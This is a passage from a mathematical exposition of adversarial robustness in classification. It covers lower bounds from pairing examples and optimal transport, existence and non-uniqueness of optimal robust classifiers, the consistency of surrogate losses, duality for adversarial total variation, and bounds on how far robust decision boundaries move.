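In two dimensions, curvature also matters. Suppose a disc of radius $R$ has label $+1$ and its surroundings, with equal density, have label $-1$. A classifier that follows the labels has a loss of $4\pi\varepsilon R$, and shrinking the disc by $\varepsilon$ reduces this to $4\pi\varepsilon(R-\varepsilon)$. For $R\le2\varepsilon$, no example in the disc can be made safe without a larger loss outside it, and the best classifier may give the disc the same label as its surroundings. The fine detail lost in these examples is in how the classes fill the input space, not in the small details of a picture.

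### Lower bounds from pairing examples

Pairing examples shows that no other region does better on the interval. Bungert and colleagues consider two equally likely examples, at $-1$ and $1$, with opposite labels. With $\varepsilon=1.5$ the adversary can move either of them to 0. Whichever label the classifier gives 0, it is wrong for one of the two examples, so the adversarial risk is at least 1/2.

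The same argument works for whole distributions. Pair probability mass from one class with equal mass from the other, always less than $2\varepsilon$ away. Each pair has a point that both members can reach, so at least one member fails. If the classes are equally likely, this gives

$$\text{adversarial risk}\;\ge\;\tfrac12(1-T),$$

where $T$ is the smallest share of mass that has to move $2\varepsilon$ or more when one class distribution turns into the other. Finding $T$ is an optimal transport problem, and Bhagoji and colleagues and Pydi and Jog studied adversarial risk from this angle.

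Shifting the left half of the interval of width 0.3 to the left by 0.15, and the right half to the right by 0.15, pairs all of it with $-1$ examples. The risk is therefore at least 0.3, so erasing the interval is optimal. For an interval of width 0.5, shifts of just under 0.2 pair nearly 0.2 of it at each end with $-1$ examples, which gives the bound of 0.4.

On a finite sample with two classes, pairing examples gives the exact minimum number of failures. If we connect every two examples with opposite labels that are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the failures must include at least one example from every connected pair. Conversely, for any set that includes at least one example from every pair, a classifier can protect all the examples outside the set by answering $+1$ within $\varepsilon$ of the remaining $+1$ examples and $-1$ elsewhere. By König's theorem on bipartite graphs, the size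 of the smallest such set equals the largest number of connected pairs that share no example.

At the usual radius, this minimum is zero for any two CIFAR-10 classes, because training images from different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

### Existence and uniqueness

It isn't obvious that any classifier attains the lowest possible adversarial risk. Changing a classifier's answer at a single point doesn't affect ordinary risk when the data have a density, but it can raise adversarial risk, because the adversary can move many inputs to that point. Bungert and colleagues solve a version of the problem that ignores sets of measure zero, then use that solution to build one for the original problem. They thereby prove that an optimal classifier exists under technical conditions on the space and the distribution. Awasthi and colleagues, and Pydi and Jog, proved existence for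 an adversary who can also move inputs by exactly $\varepsilon$.

The minimiser of adversarial risk is not unique, even for the interval. With $a=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each end of the $+1$ region can move by up to 0.1 in either direction without changing the adversarial risk of 0.4. The region can therefore have any width from 0.3 to 0.7, and the classifier's ordinary risk ranges from 0 to 0.2.

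The set of solutions does have some structure. The perimeter satisfies

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A\cup B)+\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A\cap B)\le\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)+\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(B),$$

and ordinary risk satisfies the same relation with equality. If $A$ and $B$ are both optimal, the risks of their union and intersection therefore add up to at most twice the minimum, so both of these are optimal too. Bungert and colleagues use this to prove that there is a smallest and a largest optimal region. For Euclidean perturbations they also prove that at least one optimal region has a smooth boundary, whose slope changes by at most a constant times the cube root of the distance along it. This holds for finite samples too, and even when the best classifier without an adversary has a ragged boundary.

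Uniqueness results need further conditions, and Frank has identified some for specific settings. Bungert and Stinson showed that if several classifiers have the lowest ordinary risk, then as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the classifiers that minimise adversarial risk approach one of them with the shortest weighted boundary.

### Losses that lead to the wrong classifier

Training minimises a smoother loss instead of the number of errors, which can change which classifier is preferred. Suppose every example sits at $x=0$, its label is the toss of a fair coin, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. A constant classifier has an adversarial risk of 50%, the best possible. The score $f(x)=cx$ with $c>0$ has an adversarial risk of 100%, because the adversary can always move the input to the wrong side of zero. But its worst-case logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{0.1c})$, which is 0.698 at $c=0.1$ and approaches 0.693,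 the lowest value any score can achieve on these data, as $c$ shrinks to zero. Driving the loss towards its minimum therefore doesn't guarantee a low adversarial risk.

The hinge loss fails in the same way, as does any convex loss that decreases with the margin, because its average over the two labels is lowest at a score of zero. Capping the hinge loss at 1 fixes this example, since a constant score of 1 then has an average loss of 1/2, while scores near zero have a loss of about 1. However, the capped loss is not convex. Awasthi and colleagues studied more generally which losses are consistent, meaning that minimising them also minimises adversarial risk. Frank and Niles-Weed developed an existence theory for such losses.

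### Adversarial total variation and its dual

The error count itself has a convex version. Replace the region $A$ by a function $u$ with values between 0 and 1, and define its adversarial total variation as

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\frac1\varepsilon\int\Big(\sup_{B_\varepsilon(x)}u-u(x)\Big)d\rho_-(x)+\frac1\varepsilon\int\Big(u(x)-\inf_{B_\varepsilon(x)}u\Big)d\rho_+(x),$$

where $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. If $u$ is 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere, this is $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$. With $z=1$ for label $+1$ and $z=0$ for label $-1$, the relaxed problem is to minimise $\mathbb{E}|u(x)-z|+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)$.

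Bungert and colleagues prove that this relaxation has the same minimum as the original problem. The objective equals the adversarial risk of the region $\{u\ge t\}$, averaged over all thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1. For a solution $u$, this average equals the minimum risk, which is possible only if almost every threshold gives an optimal classifier. The problem is convex in $u$, but $u$ ranges over all functions on the input space, and for images there are far too many of these to search directly.

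Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, rewrote the total variation in a form that an algorithm could use. The largest value of a continuous $u$ in a closed ball is also its largest average over all probability distributions on that ball. Choosing one distribution for every input gives a random rule $m$ for moving inputs by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $(mu)(x)$ be the average value of $u$ after $x$ has moved. Then

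$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\max_{m^-,\,m^+}\frac1\varepsilon\Big[\int(m^-u-u)\,d\rho_-+\int(u-m^+u)\,d\rho_+\Big].$$

For fixed rules, the bracket is linear in $u$. The theorem requires a space where every closed and bounded set is compact, such as Euclidean space, and the maximum is always attained. If the whole space is compact, they also characterise every subgradient of $\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon$ at $u$. Each one comes from a pair of maximising rules, and has the form

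$$\frac1\varepsilon\big(m^-\rho_--\rho_-+\rho_+-m^+\rho_+\big),$$

where $m\rho$ is the distribution of the data after the move.

For example, let all the data lie at 0 with label $-1$, and take $u(x)=|x|$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1, with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The adversary does equally well by moving the data to $-0.1$ or to $0.1$, and any split of the mass between these two points gives a subgradient.

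The corollary of Mądry and colleagues fails when there are ties of this kind, and Bungert and Schmitt consider a unique worst perturbation too strong an assumption for most real cases. The ties are harmless for functions, because $\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon$ is convex and every maximising rule gives a valid subgradient, but this doesn't carry over to the parameters of a network.

Optimal classifiers jump from 0 to 1, so they aren't continuous. For bounded functions that may jump, Bungert and Schmitt prove a similar formula on separable metric spaces if both classes have densities with respect to a common reference measure. Here the supremum usually isn't attained, and they can describe the subgradients only as limits. They present the work as a first step. In image denoising, the same kind of dual formula led to algorithms that alternate between the function and the dual variable and provably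 converge.

### How far the boundary moves

The interval and disc examples suggest that an adversary shifts the boundary by about $\varepsilon$ unless it erases something. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved upper bounds on this shift. They compare an optimal robust region $A_\varepsilon$ with $A_0$, the region where $+1$ is the more likely label. Their measure is the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point of one region lies from the other, within a bounded part of the input space. The assumptions are:

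- The densities of the two classes are continuous and never both zero, and near the boundary of $A_0$ they change at a bounded rate.
- The difference between the densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary.
- The boundary is locally the graph of a function with bounded slope, so it may have corners but no cusps.

Then every optimal $A_\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon\le1$ lies within $C\sqrt\varepsilon$ of $A_0$. If the boundary is also smooth, meaning that its normal direction changes at a bounded rate, the distance is at most $C\varepsilon$. Both results hold for any norm, though the definition of smoothness depends on the norm. The constants depend on the densities, the norm, the dimension and the part of the space under study.

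The proof removes a ball from $A_\varepsilon$ at the place where $A_\varepsilon$ extends furthest beyond $A_0$, by a distance $D$. The $-1$ examples inside a ball of radius $r$ become safe. The $+1$ examples that become vulnerable lie in a ball of radius $r+2\varepsilon$, whose volume in $d$ dimensions is larger by a factor of about $1+2d\varepsilon/r$. With $r=D/2$, the extra volume adds risk of order $d\varepsilon/D$, while the excess of $-1$ examples is at least of order $D$. If $D$ were much larger than $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$, removing the ball would lower the risk, so $A_\varepsilon$ would not be optimal. Next to a smooth boundary, the ball can keep a fixed size as $D$ shrinks, which improves the bound on $D$ to order $d\varepsilon$.

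A rough calculation suggests that the square root is unavoidable at corners. Rounding a corner in the plane at scale $r$ shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to $r$, which reduces the penalty on boundary length by about $\varepsilon r$. It also misclassifies an area of order $r^2$ where the densities differ by about $r$, which increases the classification error by order $r^3$. These two changes balance when $r$ is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

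An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. For 10,000 pixels and $\varepsilon=0.03$, that is 0.9996, whereas $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.17. Both bounds also have unknown constant factors.

Morris and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers sacrifice little accuracy if the set of available classifiers is rich enough. They contrast this with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as a result about linear classifiers. But that theorem covers every classifier, and the two results measure different things. In the data with 10,000 weak features, a typical example lies only 0.03 from the boundary of the averaging classifier in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Moving that boundary by 0.06 changes the answer for almost every example of one class. A small shift in position can therefore be a large loss of accuracy when most of the data lie close to the boundary,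 as they can in high dimensions. (Those data also fall outside the new theorem, because their strong feature takes only two values and so has no density.)

### From the ideal classifier to a trained one

Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, where the classifier minimises adversarial risk on $n$ training examples. It requires a bounded region where both classes have a density above some positive constant, so every input could have either label, which is a strange assumption for photographs. ChatGPT 5.6 supplied the first proof of an inequality that extends this version to norms such as $\ell_\infty$.

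Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples must be of order $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ for boundaries with corners and slightly more than $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ for the better rate at smooth ones. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and ten dimensions, these are $10^{15}$ and $10^{20}$. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and $\varepsilon=0.3$, even the smaller number is about $10^{615}$.

At realistic sample sizes, the perimeter computed on the training data does little to determine which classifier a network will become. No two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are close enough for the allowed perturbations to move both to the same point, so a very large number of classifiers have zero adversarial risk on the training set. These classifiers all have zero perimeter, because no training image lies in the strips around their decision boundaries, yet they can disagree on almost any test image. Bungert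 and colleagues suggest training models that can represent regions with smooth boundaries, but add that several points must be resolved before this becomes an algorithm. Until then, the architecture, the surrogate loss and the path of gradient descent determine which of these classifiers training finds.
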